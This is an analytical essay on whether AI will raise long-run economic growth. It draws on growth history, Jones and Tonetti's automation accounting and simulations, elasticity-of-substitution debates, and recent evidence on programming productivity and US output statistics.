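The faster productivity growth lasted about a decade. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, puts growth in output per hour at 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and 1.6% since. An extra 0.9 percentage points of growth a year for ten years leaves output per hour about 9% higher, which raises its level but not its long-run growth rate.

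Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) distinguish inventions such as the light bulb, whose effect on growth fades once everyone has one, from general-purpose technologies, whose effect lasts longer. Computing led to many further inventions, including the web and the smartphone, but its measured effect on growth still faded within about ten years.

### Two readings of the 2% line

American income per person kept growing by about 2% a year on average while electricity and computing spread. One interpretation that Jones considers in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) is that major technologies do not change the long-run growth rate, so AI probably won't either. In a passage quoted by Conversable Economist, Jones points out that some of these technologies even automated parts of research by providing better scientific instruments. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing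 power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but growth is no faster than it was then.

The other reading is that growth would have slowed if new technologies had not kept replacing those whose gains were running out. Jones suggests that AI could be the next replacement and keep growth at 2% for another 50 years, so this reading does not by itself imply that AI will raise growth. But it does imply that 2% is not a natural limit, and growth might rise above it if machines did all of an inventor's work, which electricity and computers could not do.

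British history gives the second reading little support. Some historians blamed a late Victorian slowdown in productivity growth on the gap between steam and electricity. Crafts finds that steam's contribution to that growth fell by less than 0.2 percentage points after 1870, and that steam power was still spreading quickly through industry. The slowdown itself largely disappears under statistical testing.

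American productivity figures fit it better. David cites a measure of total factor productivity, adjusted for improvements in the quality of workers and equipment, that grew by about 1.4% a year from 1890 to 1966 but by only 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989. Income per person stayed near the 2% line partly because women entered the workforce and the baby boomers grew up, which raised the share of the population with jobs, a change that can happen only once. The steady growth of income is therefore less convincing evidence of a stable law, because it hides large changes in productivity growth and employment.

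Jones considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth. In his 2025 talk he called continued growth of 2% a year the worst case. He expects profound change over 25 years but not necessarily over five, because the tasks that improve most slowly will delay the gains. Electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy.

### Gordon's case for slow growth

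The economist Robert Gordon made the best-known case for slow growth in his 2016 book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*. He argued that the inventions of the late nineteenth century, above all electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water, changed daily life in ways that could happen only once. People who had carried water by hand got taps. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of a jet by 1958, and airliners have become no faster since. Gordon estimates that total factor productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970, roughly three times as fast as afterwards. In his view, computers mainly transformed entertainment, communication and information processing, and so produced only a short surge in productivity growth after 1995.

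He also expected several "headwinds" to slow growth, including an ageing population, stagnating education and high public debt. He forecast that from 2015 to 2040 output per hour would grow by 1.2% a year and output per person by 0.8%.

The Moscow Times (2013) had already published a reply to this kind of pessimism. In 1873, 45 years after work began on the first American railway, the mail-order company Montgomery Ward was one year old and the first Sears catalogue was still twenty years away. These companies later used the railways to create a national market for consumer goods, so anyone judging railways in 1873 would have missed much of their effect. Similarly, factories were only beginning to exploit electricity 45 years after Edison's station opened. This is a fair warning against judging a technology too early, but a weaker defence of computing now. The microprocessor is 55 years old,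 and online shopping, the obvious counterpart of mail order, grew large during the slow years after 2005.

Gordon's forecast has had mixed results. Productivity growth stayed well below its earlier average for most of the period since he first made the argument, but output per person has grown about twice as fast as he predicted. His pessimistic predictions about technology have been less accurate than those about productivity. He expected AI to replace people slowly and thought driverless cars would matter little. By 2025, Jones was describing driverless taxis as an ordinary sight in San Francisco and reporting that an AI model had taken five minutes to solve a growth model he had spent a couple of hours on. Such abilities are evidence against the claim that the important inventions are all in the past, but they do not show how much the economy will gain from them.

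### How fast economies have grown by copying

Economies at the technological frontier have never sustained growth near 10% a year, but several poorer economies have. Japan did so from the mid-1950s to 1973, and China for about three decades after 1978. In their debate, Clancy and Besiroglu also discuss Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea. Besiroglu argues that these cases make it unreasonable to start by giving very fast growth a tiny probability.

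Economists call these countries' experience catch-up growth, because most of the technology they needed already existed elsewhere. A country that starts with a tenth of frontier income and grows by 8% a year per person, while the frontier grows by 2%, catches up in about 40 years. It then has to invent new technology like everyone else. Japan's growth fell to about 4% a year after 1973 and about 1% after 1990.

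Copying also saves a country from much of the trial and error that delayed electrification. A Korean manufacturer in the 1970s could import machines with motors already attached, copy a factory layout that Americans had taken decades to work out, and sell its products to richer countries. The world as a whole has no richer economy to copy from or trade with, so catch-up growth is weak evidence of how quickly the frontier could advance.

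Catch-up growth is evidence of how fast people can build and reorganise. Countries that grew at 10% a year, a rate that raises output 2.6-fold in ten years and about 17-fold in thirty, had to build power stations, ports and whole cities while millions of workers left farming. If AI supplied new technology as readily as foreign companies once supplied existing designs, the time needed to build factories and retrain workers would not keep growth at 2% a year. It might still prevent explosive growth of 30% a year, which would raise output almost 14-fold in ten years.

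### Which history to compare with

Clancy and Besiroglu disagree partly because Clancy starts from the first Industrial Revolution and Besiroglu from the invention of farming. Growth has stayed near 2% since 1870, which suggests that the next technology will leave it there, but the record since 10,000 BC suggests that growth rates eventually jump.

The shorter record has much better data, but it contains few independent cases. Suppose one counts electricity, the internal combustion engine and computing as three technologies that could have raised long-run growth and did not. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a few cases, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives the next technology a 1 in 5 chance of raising growth. This is a weak reason to expect no acceleration, and it assumes that AI is like the earlier technologies.

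Besiroglu thinks AI is different because earlier technologies did not fully replace workers, so the supply of workers and inventors could grow only as fast as the population. That limit has held since 1870, so growth since then cannot show what happens without it. In the longer record, higher output did lead to more inventors, but only through births. Clancy replies that none of the earlier accelerations came from a sudden influx of intelligence, so neither record contains a close precedent.

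Electricity and computing are the better comparison if AI continues to do only some tasks, but the longer historical record becomes more relevant if AI can do all of them. The first decades might look much the same in either case. In 1830, six decades after Watt patented his steam engine, British output per person was growing by only about half a per cent a year.

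## Evidence from growth accounting and simulation

American income per person grew by about 2% a year for 150 years, while machines took over a great deal of human work. Knowing how much of that growth came from automation would help economists estimate what further automation would do. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) try to measure automation's contribution by dividing past productivity growth among its sources. They then use the results to simulate future growth.

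### Automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti's model has a fixed list of tasks. As in Zeira's model, firms give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. People and machines are perfect substitutes within a task, but one task is a poor substitute for another. Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, at 0.3, which makes every task a weak link.

Suppose a machine costs twice as much as the workers who now do a task, and becomes 4% cheaper each year relative to them. The firm buys it after about 18 years. On that day the machine and the workers cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving. After another 18 years, the task costs half as much as it would have with workers. Jones and Tonetti express this as

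TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

Baseline growth includes people getting better at their tasks and everything else that raises productivity, such as better products. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the equation is roughly 1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%. Machines improved at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did, and this difference accounts for all the growth.

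In the baseline, labour productivity as Jones and Tonetti define it grew by 2.3% a year. Automation raises this measure even if people get no better at their work, because the same workforce concentrates on fewer tasks. When σ is 0.3, automating 1% of the remaining human tasks adds 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.4%. Machines took over an estimated 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, which adds 2.4% and, surprisingly, leaves nothing for human improvement. Jones and Tonetti point out that the official data already subtract the effect of education. They also doubt that a graduate without a computer is much better at inverting a matrix today than in 1950.

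No statistical agency records when machines took over each task. Jones and Tonetti therefore asked Deep Research, an OpenAI research tool built on a language model, to list at least 100 essential tasks in each industry and estimate the share of each task that machines did in each decade. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

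Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken on another task, at least 87% of later TFP growth in private business would have disappeared. The tasks that machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, and further improvement at those tasks would hardly have mattered. They calculate that stopping automation in 1987 instead would have removed half of later TFP growth in retail and software, 57% in car manufacturing and 20% in computer manufacturing.

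The 87% figure is sensitive to σ. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5, which would mean that productivity would have fallen without new automation. The estimate of how fast machines took over tasks matters even more. If the true rate was half the Deep Research estimate, the difference between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1, and nearly all growth came from the baseline.

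Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to get a margin of error. Repetition would show whether the tool gives consistent answers, but checking whether they are right would require comparing them with historical records. The task lists could also bias the result. They include only tasks that existed in 1950 and omit later work, such as repairing computers, so they may overstate how much of today's work machines do. The results have already changed between versions. Jones and Tonetti's January draft put the difference between machines and people at 5 points or more. In a talk on *Past Automation and Future AI* the following month, they attributed around half of past growth to automation, according to a summary by Balsinde.

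### The weak-links formula

Computing is the best-known case of something essential becoming almost free, but computers' share of income in American private business fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. When σ is below 1, people buy more of whatever becomes cheap, but not enough to keep spending on it constant. Suppose two industries each receive half of all spending, and one cuts its price to a tenth. If σ is 0.3, the quantity people buy from it only about doubles relative to the other industry, and its share of spending falls to 17%.

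Economists call this shift of spending towards whatever improves slowly, which holds back total growth, the Baumol effect, after William Baumol.

Jones and Tonetti use the same logic to calculate how much the economy would gain if machines could do some tasks in unlimited quantity. If those tasks now account for a share s of income, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The formula follows from the building firm's output equation in the first section, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. Each group of tasks contributes a fraction of Y^ρ equal to its share of income. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so an unlimited quantity of one group reduces its contribution to zero, and Y^ρ falls to 1 − s times its old value. Raising 1 − s to the power 1/ρ gives the factor by which output rises.

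Software is about 2% of American GDP. Cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer, is about a third of GDP if it makes up half of all pay. The last column adds an assumption, absent from Jones and Tonetti, that the people who did the cognitive work can move into the remaining human jobs and be as productive there as anyone else.

| σ | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work | Same, if displaced workers take other jobs |
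|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 368% |

Jones and Tonetti report 18% instead of 19%. Conversable Economist's article on Jones's work also reports a 19% gain, but for cognitive work that makes up half of all inputs. The formula gives 19% for that share when σ is 0.2.

These gains are small for unlimited quantities of anything, but the formula assumes that nothing else changes. In practice, half the workforce would need other work. If they doubled the number of people in construction, nursing and other physical jobs, the gain at a σ of 0.3 would rise from 19% to 48%. If firms also doubled their capital, output would be 2.4 times its starting level, which is still a level effect but a much larger one than the formula implies.

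### Two simulated futures

The formula leaves out research, which could keep adding to the tasks that machines can do. So Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. They set β at 3 and λ at 1, and assume that people get 0.5% better at their tasks each year.

In the first simulation, machines keep improving at their historical rate. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. Jones and Tonetti run three versions. In one, machines eventually do every task. In another, people always keep 3% of tasks. In the third, the human share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

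The three versions look the same for the next 75 years. After that, growth explodes with full automation, but eventually falls to about 0.5% a year if people keep 3% of the tasks. If history continues in this way, several more decades of growth data would not show which of these outcomes to expect.

In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in computer manufacturing, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and reaches 9.6% by 2040. Output becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Jones's slides from May 2026 give a newer figure of 13% growth by 2040. But the simulation begins in 2020 with growth already at 4.2%, about twice the usual American rate. Growth did not speed up like that, so the simulation's dates are several years too early even if machines everywhere do start to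 improve this quickly.

Whether growth eventually explodes depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ, in the version where the human share of tasks keeps shrinking. It is the percentage by which income per person eventually rises when the economy has 1% more output to draw on for research. Above 1, growth explodes, much as it does when the sum in Davidson and colleagues' condition exceeds 1. Below 1, it settles at

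long-run growth = Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

Φ is 0.95 in the first simulation and about 2 in the second. If the population grows by 1% a year, a Φ of 0.95 gives long-run growth of 19%, although the economy takes centuries to approach that rate. A Φ of 0.90 would give 9%. In either case, long-run growth would be zero if the population stopped growing, which Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect to happen within a few decades.

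Φ also depends on σ. Jones and Tonetti approximate it by adding the rate of human improvement to the automation rate divided by 1 − σ, then dividing by the growth of total output. For private business this is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or about 1. If σ were 0.5 instead of 0.3, the same calculation would give 1.3, and growth would explode even if automation continued at its historical pace, though a rough formula in their appendix puts the explosion about 170 years away.

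### Simulations with faster growth

Other simulations with weak links produce much faster growth. *GATE* (2025) describes a model from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, that connects spending on chips and AI research to the share of tasks AI can do, and that share to output. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires AI that can do 50 to 70% of tasks. For comparison, they cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to American GDP over ten years.

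Potlogea and Ho conclude that sceptics overrate the Baumol effect. GATE's default σ is about 0.6, and lower values usually don't prevent explosive growth. They then made the model more pessimistic by assuming that AI companies capture only part of the value they create, that investors are unsure how much work AI will ever be able to do, and that displaced workers cannot change jobs. Growth still reaches 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks.

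GATE reaches these rates by assuming enormous investment. In the model, the best level of AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion planned for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. The model also predicts 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. They think the gap between this level of investment and actual spending is partly a sign that the world invests too little in AI, but it could equally mean that the model leaves out whatever makes investors cautious. The model omits the slow spread of new technology through companies and the difficulty of building robots, which would lower its growth forecasts, but it also omits growth in ordinary productivity, which would raise them.

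Fast growth from automating 30% of tasks would be temporary unless AI went on to take over more tasks. At GATE's default σ, unlimited AI in 30% of human tasks multiplies the total work done by at most 2.5, even if all workers move to the other 70%. If capital kept pace, this would allow about five years of growth at 20%.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, gets a similar result from a different model. In its most extreme scenario, AI does 30% of all human work by 2030, including nearly half of cognitive work, and cuts the cost of the work it does by more than half. American growth then reaches 15% a year. The paper sets σ at 0.5 and gives no probability for the scenario.

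Charles Jones is an author of both this paper and the one with Tonetti, so the contrast between 15% growth in 2030 and 2.5% in 2075 is not a dispute between two schools of economists. The main difference is the speed of automation. In Jones and Tonetti's accounting, as long as capital's share of income is steady, growth of income per person is roughly the rate of human improvement plus the automation rate divided by 1 − σ:

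| Growth of income per person | Remaining human tasks automated each year if σ = 0.3 | If σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| 15% | 10% | 7% |
| 30% | 21% | 15% |

Historically, machines have taken over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, and about 4% in the fastest industries. For growth to become explosive, they would have to take over tasks at roughly ten times the usual rate at either value of σ. The disagreement over how well tasks substitute for each other therefore matters less than the one over how quickly AI will take them over.

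The blogger Bayesian Investor argues that once no essential task needs people, the economy can build more of whatever does the work, and σ between human and machine tasks stops mattering. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will still be rewiring renovated buildings and running kindergartens for decades. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match people at such jobs by about 2030, where growth depends on those jobs, and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. This forecast depends on robots improving as quickly as AI has at cognitive work. Even if they do, energy and materials would become the weak links and could also keep growth below 30%.

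### What the historical average leaves out

Jones and Tonetti's estimates describe automation in general, and most of their data end between 2017 and 2023. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that an economist could have built the same model ten years ago, and suggests several changes. Coey was responding to the January draft, in which AI raised output by only 4% by 2040.

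In the model, a new idea improves machines at every task according to a fixed pattern. In reality, companies have strong reasons to work on whatever is holding back production, because weak links are scarce and earn high returns. But companies had the same reasons in the past, so the 1.7% historical rate already includes their efforts. Even well-funded efforts can take a long time. Jones notes that driverless cars competed in a desert race held by an American military research agency in 2005, more than 20 years ago. AI would change the forecast only if it made such efforts more productive than they were in the past.

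Coey also suggests treating AI systems as digital workers, with a stock that grows through its own investment. This would mainly change how fast the stock can grow, because capital in the model can already do whole tasks without people, and firms can already build more of it. In the model, 20% of output goes to investment in capital of all kinds, whereas a company can run another copy of an AI system as soon as it has a spare chip.

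Coey's objection to Jones and Tonetti's use of a single stock of ideas is harder to answer. They set β at 3 for all ideas, so better AI software is no easier to invent than a better tractor. Davidson and colleagues' model gives hardware and software their own, much lower βs, so AI can speed up its own improvement long before it affects most of the economy. Coey adds that AI could change λ and β by helping scientists find and combine earlier work and choose better experiments. The evidence for this was still anecdotal when Coey wrote in March 2026.

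Research may also have weak links. Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) that bottlenecks could limit growth even if AI automates much of research. Like Charles Jones and Tonetti, he judges a task's importance by its share of costs.

Suppose AI could do unlimited amounts of the reading, coding and analysis that make up half the cost of research, while laboratory work stayed the same. Under the weak-links formula with σ at 0.3, research effort would rise by about 35%. Technology that had been improving by 1% a year would at first improve by 1.35%. With a β of 3.1, it would end up only about 10% more advanced than it would otherwise have been.

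Korinek and colleagues find an even smaller effect in the short run. In their extreme scenario, research financed by a larger economy raises the stock of ideas by 0.6% by 2030. They say this is probably a lower bound, because their model does not let new ideas speed up automation. In Jones's simple example of a bottleneck, computers invert matrices almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

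### Whether past estimates of σ apply to AI

Direct evidence on σ between tasks is scarce, so Jones and Tonetti rely mostly on estimates of σ between capital and labour. When machines become cheaper, a firm can use more of them on the tasks they already do, or give them tasks that people used to do. The estimates include both responses, but σ between tasks includes only the first, so the estimates should, if anything, be higher than σ between tasks. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies in which the average estimate is 0.3. The estimates in two more recent papers are 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7.

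Korinek and colleagues take their value of 0.5 from a study of three broad groups of occupations, and note that other estimates are above 1. If nothing else changes, unlimited cognitive work adds 19% to output at a value of 0.3 and 158% at 0.7. At 1 or above, it would make output infinite.

A larger problem is that most of these studies observe modest changes, such as a factory using somewhat more machinery after wages rise. The formula applies the same σ to an unlimited supply of cognitive work, but σ need not stay constant over such a range. It could be higher in the long run, as companies redesign products to need less of whatever is scarce. A builder, for example, might assemble houses in a factory and send fewer people to the site. But σ could also be lower, because the first uses of cheap software may replace much other work while later uses replace almost none.

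Some recent models drop the assumption of a constant σ. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fixed cost of training an AI system for a task, which a large company can spread over more work than a small one. How easily AI replaces labour then depends on the scale of the work. In *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons’ Paradox in AI Labor Markets?*, Narayanan and Pace (2025) let the elasticity between people and AI change over time and work out when AI switches from complementing workers to replacing them. An estimate of the elasticity from before the switch would be misleading afterwards.

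The history of computing is stronger evidence for a low σ because computing power became millions of times cheaper and its share of income still fell. But that history mostly concerns tasks computers could already do, such as calculation and storing records, whereas AI allows them to do tasks that only people could do before. In Jones and Tonetti's model, cheaper machines reduce capital's share of income while new automation raises it, so the past fall in computers' share does not settle what will happen if AI makes the effect of new automation much larger.

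### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus proposed using income shares to check whether a singularity is approaching. He asks how easily information (computing and software) can replace other inputs. If it replaces them easily, cheaper computing should raise capital's share of income towards 100%, and productivity and wages should grow faster and faster. Most of his tests were negative. Capital's share had risen, but too slowly for a singularity to be near.

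Jones and Tonetti's figures allow a rough update of two of these measures. Capital's share of income in American private business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. At that pace it would reach 100% in about 150 years. Some of the rise may come from higher profits rather than automation, because their method counts profits as capital income. Computers' share of income has fallen since 2000, whereas it would rise in the approach to a singularity. Output per hour has grown more slowly since 2007 than it did in the previous sixty years.

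These results are evidence against an acceleration already well under way by 2023, but much weaker evidence about one that starts later. In Jones and Tonetti's first simulation, a test based on growth rates would miss a coming explosion for most of a century. In the second, growth doubles almost at once, so the same test would detect the change within a few years. Computers' share of income might give an earlier signal, since it should start to rise if AI takes over human tasks faster than computing gets cheaper.

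## Measured effects of AI so far

Most of the data behind Jones and Tonetti's estimates end by 2023, when AI could do little work without constant help. Software development is the best place to look for AI's more recent effects, because programmers adopted it early and their tools record almost every step from a line of code to a finished product.

### Programming

Early experiments gave mixed results. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three experiments in which companies gave randomly chosen developers an assistant that suggested code as they typed. Among the 4,867 developers, those with the assistant completed 26% more tasks. But *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) cites a 2025 trial in which experienced developers were 19% less productive with more advanced tools.

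*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) that each engineer completed. The company did not reach that goal until the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with use, to about 1.5 times its earlier level. That estimate excludes the effect of anything that changed output for all developers in the same month, so it leaves part of the doubling unexplained.

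The pull requests got larger, and developers did not have to undo more of them later. This suggests that developers were not just inflating a count that managers had made a target, for instance by splitting work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. The gain was barely present in older code, and the company put no limit on how much AI its staff could use, so He and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound for the industry.

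Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Tools that suggest code raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the gain to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The effect shrinks steadily from code to finished software:

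| Measure of output | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The number of new apps has also grown since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store and less in Google's Play Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in these stores or on SourceForge. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. These data exclude software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

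### Why the gains shrink

Before a company can release a program, someone has to decide what it should do, check the code and fix what goes wrong. These stages are weak links. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assumed for the whole economy. Their estimate is rare direct evidence on tasks within a single production process.

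The formula for the building firm in the first section shows how strong this limit is if code takes the place of plans, review takes the place of bricklaying, and σ is 0.25. If programmers produce 2.8 times as much code but review stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

Companies can also automate review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests, and within months software was reviewing more of them than people did. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat, although some faults take years to appear. If AI can review code as well as it writes it, the low elasticity between writing and review no longer matters, and the bottleneck moves to choosing what to build and finding people who want it. MIT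 Sloan, the business school where Demirer teaches, similarly concludes from the study that the gains depend on whether AI eases the later stages.

### AI research

Most growth models with a singularity depend on machines doing research, so AI companies' own research is a more direct test of these models than app stores are. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the rate was 79% for monitoring the training of new models but only 25% for complex code that runs finished ones.

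These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give agents, and researchers presumably kept many tasks they expected agents to fail. Davidson and colleagues' condition for accelerating growth concerns the share of all research that machines do, so the 46% can't be used for it. Longer tasks also need more supervision. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

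In August, AI agents in OpenAI's research ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. By October, the median researcher there used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $550,000 over 230 working days. That is comparable to a high salary, though running its own models presumably costs OpenAI less than the list price.

But these are measures of research effort, R in the idea production function, not of how much faster the technology improves as a result. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the computing power available for them had also increased substantially. eWeek points out that this makes the agents' contribution hard to isolate. Even a clear rise in experiments would not be enough to establish faster progress, because AI could be making it easier to run experiments that teach researchers little.

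### Output per hour

The newest American figures, published on 8 December 2026 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), cover businesses outside farming:

| Period | Annual growth of output per hour |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026, annualised | 4.9% |

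Productivity growth has recovered from the slow years after 2007. Growth of 2.3% a year instead of 1.5% has left output per hour about 5% higher than it would otherwise have been. But 2.3% is almost exactly the average since 1947, and several years of the recovery came before most companies used AI. The recovery period also includes the pandemic, which changed where and how people worked. The 2.3% rate alone therefore can't show how much of the recovery came from AI.

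The 4.9% in the last row is the highest quarterly figure since 2020, but it is a poor guide to the trend. It is an annualised rate, which shows what growth would be if one quarter's pace lasted a year. Output per hour rose by about 1.2% in the quarter. The bureau's preliminary figure was 3.6%, so a revision of about 0.3% to the level of output per hour raised the annualised rate by 1.3 percentage points. The estimate for the whole year changed less, from 2.1% in the bureau's earlier notice, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, to 2.4%.

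GDP figures are equally noisy. The Bureau of Economic Analysis first estimated annualised growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.4%, then revised it to 4.3% (*GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). It raised its figure for the second quarter from 1.5% (*GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026*) to 2.2% a month later (*GDP (Third Estimate)*). Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports growth of 0.1% at the start of 2025, 4% in the next quarter and 0.2% at the end of the year. Chinn's *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (2026) puts early estimates for the last quarter of 2026 at around 2.9%.

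Labour's share of output may be more informative. It fell to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. A falling labour share means a rising capital share, which Nordhaus proposed as a sign of an approaching singularity. Automation would raise capital's share, but so would higher profits unrelated to automation, and profits per unit of output at non-financial companies rose 18.7% over the year.

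### Investment in AI and gains from using it

Building a data centre adds to GDP even if the centre is never put to productive use. Much of AI's visible effect on growth so far comes from this kind of investment. In the first estimate for the third quarter, US business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7%, investment in information-processing equipment at 37.4% and investment in software at 9.6%, as Wiseman (2026) reports in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*.

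Equipment and software investment each make up roughly 2% of GDP. Together they contributed up to about 0.9 percentage points of the 3.4% annualised growth. Not all of this investment is for AI, and the estimate leaves out data-centre buildings.

Much of the equipment also comes from abroad. If a company imports $10 billion of chips, investment rises by $10 billion, but statisticians subtract the same amount as imports, so GDP does not change. If half of the equipment were imported, the 0.9 points would fall to less than 0.6. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) similarly describes the contribution of AI investment as big before imports are subtracted and more modest afterwards. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that data centres also displaced housing, where investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3%.

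AI investment adds to GDP growth only while it keeps rising. If companies spent the same large sum on data centres every year, the spending would keep GDP high but add nothing to its growth. Faster growth would then have to come from what people do with AI. Output per hour does not cleanly separate the effect of using AI from the effect of investment, because it rises whenever workers get more equipment. Total factor productivity separates them better because it subtracts the contribution of growth in capital.

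The gains in programming would be hard to see in any of these figures. If output rose in proportion to releases, 30% more releases in an industry that makes up 2% of GDP would raise GDP by 0.6%. Spread over three years, that would add 0.2 percentage points a year to growth, far less than the usual revision to a quarter's growth figure.

### Estimates built up from tasks

Economists can avoid some of this noise by adding up AI's expected effects task by task. Daron Acemoglu did this in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), using the rule

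gain in TFP = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

"The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (Acemoglu, 2024) assumes that AI could help with about 20% of tasks, weighted by their value, and that using it would be worthwhile in 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of tasks. Experiments with early AI tools suggested a saving of 27% on labour, or about 14.4% of total cost. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain in total factor productivity of about 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

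Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, applied the same method to a wider range of studies and got a median of about 0.7 percentage points a year, with estimates from 0.07 to 1.24. Because the method is the same, the disagreement is almost entirely about which numbers to put into it.

Both papers relied on evidence from early chatbots and coding assistants, and later inputs are larger. In November 2025 Anthropic applied the rule to 100,000 conversations with its Claude models and estimated that the models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth for a decade. It later reduced this to about 1 point to allow for tasks that Claude fails. The original figure also left out the time people spend checking the work after the conversation ends.

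The coding results, with 2.8 times as many commits produced in the same time, imply a labour saving of 64% per commit. If AI saved that much labour on every task in Acemoglu's 20%, and companies used it for all of them, his rule would give nearly 0.7 points a year, about the same as Aghion and Bunel's median. This assumption is generous, because AI is more advanced in software than in almost any other field.

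Even if AI did all the labour in those tasks at no cost, the gain would be only about 11% over the decade, or about 1 percentage point a year. The method cannot produce explosive growth from a fixed list of tasks that covers a fifth of the economy. By construction, it gives a one-time rise in the level of output, and it leaves out any acceleration of research. Acemoglu's low estimate is a reasonable forecast for AI that helps with a modest number of existing tasks, but it is not evidence for or against the models in which machines can do nearly everything.

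The effect on growth also depends on how long the gain is assumed to take. An 11% gain spread over two years would add more than 5 percentage points to annual growth during those two years.

### How soon the statistics would show an acceleration

Since the national figures are so noisy, growth might already be accelerating without anyone being able to tell. Even the ideal observer in the model of Li and colleagues, who sees every improvement in AI software, needs time to recognise an acceleration with a 5% error rate. How much time depends on the size of each improvement:

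| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time to detection | Average time left before the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% (a doubling) | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |

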